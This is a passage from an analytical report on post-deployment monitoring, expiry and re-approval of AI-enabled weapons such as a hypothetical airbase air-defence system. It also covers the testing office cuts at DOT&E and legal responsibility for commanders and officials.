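For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and may remember earlier ones, Richard and colleagues discuss monitoring behaviour, such as which tools the system uses and in what order. Testers first run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory to learn how much the results normally vary. They can also keep a frozen copy of the certified system and occasionally give it the same live inputs as the copy in service. If the answers differ by more than the normal variation, something in the accumulated memory has probably changed the behaviour. The comparison does not show which copy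 is right. It also would not help with the cranes, because the airbase system does not learn and both copies would make the same mistake.

People therefore have to check some of the system's answers. Suppose reviewers identify 200 randomly chosen harmless objects a week and count how many raised a false alarm. At the expected rate of 2%, they would find about four. Headquarters sets a threshold of nine, and if reviewers find that many or more in a week, the crew stops relying on the 2% figure and calls the engineers.

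| True false alarm rate | Expected false alarms in 200 | Chance of reaching nine in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (as tested) | 4 | 2% |
| 4% | 8 | 41% |
| 6% | 12 | 85% |

With this threshold, the base would get an unnecessary warning about once a year. If the rate doubled, the check would probably miss it in the first week but would have an 88% chance of catching it within four. Lowering the threshold to seven would catch a doubling in 69% of weeks, but it would also produce an unnecessary warning about every nine weeks. A headquarters that wants both quick detection and few unnecessary warnings needs a larger sample.

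The calculation assumes that the reviewers know what each object was, but in combat they often don't. Suppose the crew launches six interceptors in a night and finds wreckage from four drones in the morning. The other two targets fell outside the fence, where it is too dangerous to search. The share of correct launches is between 67% and 100%, and the four known cases are not a fair sample, because a drone leaves more wreckage than a bird.

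Targeting software is even harder to check, because the evidence may lie under a collapsed building in enemy territory. Analysts may have to judge the strike from the same video they relied on to approve it. Kwik, drawing on research by Hathaway and Khan, adds that American assessments after attacks have mostly focused on whether the force achieved its objective and have rarely counted harm to civilians. A mistaken strike can therefore be recorded as a success if it destroys the intended building.

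Operators' decisions are an imperfect substitute for correct answers when judging a system's reliability. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable, but also when approving becomes a habit. They recommend recording how often operators reject the system's advice, and why. A fall in rejections from 10% to 1% should prompt a test with planted errors before anyone treats it as an improvement.

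### What US rules require after fielding

The American directive requires monitoring. For weapons that need senior review, this must track the environment, the input data and how forces use the weapon. These three categories cover most of the airbase's problems. The cranes are a change of environment, a neighbour's radar feed is a new data input, and leaving one operator in charge of twelve sites is a change of use.

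Exempt weapons, such as the airbase system, are subject only to the armed services' general duty to watch for changes in design or environment that call for more tests. Moving the system to the airport would almost certainly count as a change of environment.

After a weapon's first full operational test, engineers must test later changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The directive emphasises new "operating states". If the airbase system can be off, on standby, in manual mode or in automatic mode, it has four states and up to 12 possible switches between them. Adding a fifth state, such as "automatic against fast drones only", raises the maximum to 20. Testing the new mode by itself would miss a fault that appears only when the crew switches into it from standby, and a badly understood switch between states killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003. The directive therefore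 says that changes to these switches may require another operational test of the whole system.

In fiscal 2025, F-35 testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on one software version, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. The programme had planned three iterations of that version and needed at least 13. Rerunning old tests on new software is tedious, but it is the obvious way to catch such faults.

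### Cuts at the test office

Much of this work depends on DOT&E, which sets standards for collecting data after fielding. The directive also puts it in charge of some of the later tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and costs. It then lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Arms Control Association reported in its July/August issue that the Pentagon's latest budget request proposed a cut of two-thirds, though these figures may partly describe the same reduction.

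Hegseth's order described the functions to be cut as redundant or not required by law. Some duplication is plausible, since the armed services run their own tests, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found problems beyond duplication. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the testing office had 173 weapons programmes on its oversight list in May 2025 and later removed 90, for reasons that included cancellations and mergers. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls had grown. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps, which matters for systems that may face jamming.

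In June 2026 the office was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress, according to GAO (2026). By August it had removed the links to its annual reports from its public website. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That is a reasonable worry, but the watchdog POGO found on 17 August that the files were still on the site. The final defence bill of 8 December, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, contains a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Better access to the reports would help outsiders but would not replace the testers.

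For the airbase, this may mean that nobody outside the Army or Air Force asks for the October data. The duty to monitor still exists, but the service that wants to use the system would be checking its own work.

### Treating approval as provisional

Most rules call for a new review when the weapon, its surroundings or its use changes. In Kwik's hypothetical case of drones that misread a regional clothing pattern, none of these changed. The flaw had been there from the start, but people had only just learned of it. Kwik therefore proposes that new knowledge should also reopen a review.

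Under this proposal, which Kwik calls "iterative assessment", every approval is provisional. Reviewers keep collecting data after the system is fielded and can restrict or revoke the approval immediately. Units share incident reports with neighbouring units as well as with headquarters.

Commanders also have to act before anyone knows the cause. Kwik considers three responses to the clothing case acceptable:

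- stop using the drone;
- use it only after extra surveillance has found no local civilians in the area;
- use it only to intercept enemy counterattacks where no civilians are present.

A fourth commander who only checks that nobody is wearing distinctive clothes would be acting unreasonably. The clothing theory is correct, but the reports so far show only that the victims were local civilians. Until engineers find the cause, Kwik wants commanders to adopt the broadest plausible explanation. At the airbase, two wrong launches at cranes around sunset should therefore lead to restrictions whenever large birds are about, not just at sunset.

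Kwik is stricter about the targeting chatbot that became less accurate when officers wrote urgently, and would withdraw it for extensive testing. Telling officers to avoid certain words might fix the known fault, but a model that reacts to urgency may also react to anger or enthusiasm.

This caution is less risky with a chatbot than with an air defence, because analysts can go back to working by hand, though more slowly. If headquarters suspended automatic mode at 20 bases because of an unexplained fault at one, it might expose thousands of people to attack to avoid wasting a few interceptors. It would often be better to restrict the mode at bases with similar conditions and warn the others. Kwik allows this by making the decision depend partly on how badly the operation needs the system. Kwik also accepts that the scheme is not legally required, that it needs a lot of staff, and that tracking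 civilian harm after every attack would take surveillance aircraft away from other work.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would have made part of this reporting a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association, it would have created a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a repository helps mostly by pooling reports from many bases. If a fault appears about once in ten months at any one base, a commander on a six-month tour will probably never see it, but a repository covering 20 bases would receive about two reports a month.

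The repository would also need to record how much each base used its system. Five near misses in 10,000 hours of automatic mode are much less worrying than five in 100 hours. Without the hours, the base that reported most honestly or used its system most would look the worst. It is unclear whether the final bill kept the proposal. The bill has a section on a "test and evaluation repository", but the section's heading does not mention incidents.

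### Who is answerable

A commander who exceeds an approval has broken an order even if nobody gets hurt. An American officer can face a court martial for disobeying a lawful order or neglecting a duty. Exceeding an approval is not automatically a war crime, and an attack can be unlawful even if the commander stays within the approval.

Suppose the second commander turns on automatic mode at the airport without permission and an interceptor brings down a light aircraft. The commander's culpability depends largely on what they knew. Devitt calls an action reckless if the person could foresee the harm and did nothing to prevent it, and negligent if the person did not consider its probable consequences. A commander who had read about the 12 test runs and could see aircraft overhead was at least reckless, while one who never opened the report was probably negligent. Either could face discipline,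 but a war crimes conviction is harder to obtain. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians, while the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Ordinary negligence is not enough for direct guilt in either court.

Commanders can also be guilty through command responsibility, the rule that a superior must prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. The knowledge required for guilt varies between treaties and courts. Under Additional Protocol I, it is enough that superiors knew of the crime or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen. The Yugoslavia tribunal read a similar rule as requiring that some warning was actually available to the superior. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, covers a military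 commander who "should have known", and the court's judges have read this as a duty to make inquiries.

This doctrine applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, which software cannot do. If an operator knowingly launches at a civilian aircraft and the commander ignored earlier reports of such behaviour, the commander may be liable. If the operator made an honest mistake, there is usually no crime, so the doctrine does not apply.

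The approval itself may be unsound. Suppose headquarters had approved automatic mode at the airport on the basis of those 12 runs, and the commander followed the approval exactly. On Devitt's account, people are not to blame if others misinformed them, so the fault lies mainly with headquarters. The official who signed could face dismissal or discipline, but a criminal case would be difficult because the official neither chose the target nor commanded the crew. A signed record of the evidence would at least let investigators find out who knew about the 22% bound. Devitt warns that the public is likely to want to punish operators, while those who create, deploy and maintain the system may escape punishment. The commander might still be held partly responsible, since anyone at the base could see the airliners and no approval removes the duty to verify a target.

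Responsibility is hardest to assign when an assumption fails unnoticed. If the enemy starts coating its drones to look like birds, the first missed attack may be nobody's fault. Kwik argues that a decision-maker who did not know of a risk lacks the guilty mind that criminal law requires, even if somebody could in theory have discovered the risk. But once reports of missed attacks arrive, it becomes unreasonable to continue as before.

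That gives commanders an incentive not to look, because a commander who never samples alarms won't receive the bad news. A "should have known" standard weakens this incentive, and so does making a named person responsible for checking each assumption. An intelligence officer who has to confirm the list of enemy drones every morning and has not done so for a week has clearly neglected a duty, even if no crime was committed.

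The state may still owe compensation when no individual is guilty, because Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for everything its armed forces do. But the duty to compensate applies only to violations, and a reasonable mistake may not be one. Governments sometimes pay victims' families without admitting fault.

### When to continue, restrict, suspend or reapply

Staff at the desert base need to know in advance which changes matter. In this invented table, "restrict" means switching to manual mode and "suspend" means disabling the launchers.

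| Trigger | How the base finds out | Response | What restores automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to another base | Headquarters orders it | Suspend and reapply | Approval based on tests in the new surroundings |
| Software update | The digital fingerprint no longer matches | Suspend, then reinstall version 2.3 or reapply | The old version, or approval of the new one |
| New drone type | Wreckage, lookouts or intelligence | Restrict, and reapply to add the type | Tests against that type |
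| Cranes arrive early | Bird forecasts or the weekly comparison of inputs | Restrict | The cranes leave, or tests with cranes support a wider approval |
| No contact with air traffic control | The telephone and data link fail | Restrict once the last confirmation is an hour old | A new confirmation |
| No contact with headquarters | A routine call fails | Continue for 24 hours, then restrict | Contact, and a check for missed warnings |
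| Abort signal lost | The alarm sounds or the hourly test fails | Suspend | A repair and a successful test |
| Expiry date | The calendar, with a reminder 60 days before | Restrict and reapply | A renewed approval |

The crew can keep using the system for a day without contact with headquarters because nothing at the base has changed. After that, another base may have found a fault and been unable to warn them.

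Not every update should need a full application. Richard and colleagues mention plans that authorise a limited range of changes in advance. Headquarters could agree, for example, that engineers may correct the clock display if the new version gives the same results on recordings of all 300 test runs. The approval would then list the new fingerprint, and the crew would not have to suspend anything. A retrained model would still need a new decision, because the recordings cannot show how it handles objects they don't contain.

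### Should an approval expire by itself?

An approval without an expiry date can stay in force after its evidence is out of date and the people who understood it have left. The test report isn't looked at again because nobody has to decide whether to keep the system. Richard and colleagues recommend defined expiry conditions and making somebody responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They see the decision to field such systems as one that continues throughout their use.

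The danger is that the approval expires during an attack, or because headquarters is late renewing it. Shutting down a tank-hunting drone usually makes the people near it safer, but shutting down an air defence system may put those nearby at greater risk.

The earlier invented figures give a sense of the cost. The desert base suffers two attacks a month, each attack kills one person on average, and automatic mode stops half of them. Suppose manual mode would stop 30%. The extra deaths from a late renewal are then:

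extra deaths per month = attacks × (share stopped before − share stopped after) × deaths per attack

Switching the system off would lead to 2 × (0.5 − 0) × 1 = 1 more death a month. Switching to manual mode would lead to 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) × 1 = 0.4 more deaths a month. If attacks rose to 20 a month, the figures would be 10 and 4. When an approval expires, the system should therefore switch to manual mode. The approval for manual mode must last longer, or the crew will have nothing to fall back on. The switch should happen at a planned hour with a full crew present, and never while an interceptor is in the air.

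At 20 attacks a month, even the fallback has serious drawbacks, so there is a good case for letting a named senior officer extend automatic mode once, for 14 days, with written reasons. The officer should not be able to extend it if a condition has already failed. In the desert, an extension into October would mean using the system around cranes without having tested it around them. The likely harm is wasted interceptors, dead birds and some danger from debris. A headquarters under heavy attack might sensibly accept that if it has enough interceptors. Beside the airport, the same extension should not be available because it would put airline passengers at risk.

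Repeated extensions would turn a temporary approval into a permanent one. A second extension should require the signature of someone more senior and the data from the first 14 days, including every launch that the crew could not explain.

Renewal can be a real review that builds on evidence from the previous approval. If the crew has identified 9,000 harmless objects during August and September without one wrong launch decision, the upper bound on the rate of such errors in those conditions falls from about 1% to about 0.03%, assuming that the observations are independent. The commander could then reasonably ask for a longer approval the following summer, or more hours in automatic mode. The base would still have no evidence for October, because the 9,000 objects would include no airliners and almost no cranes.
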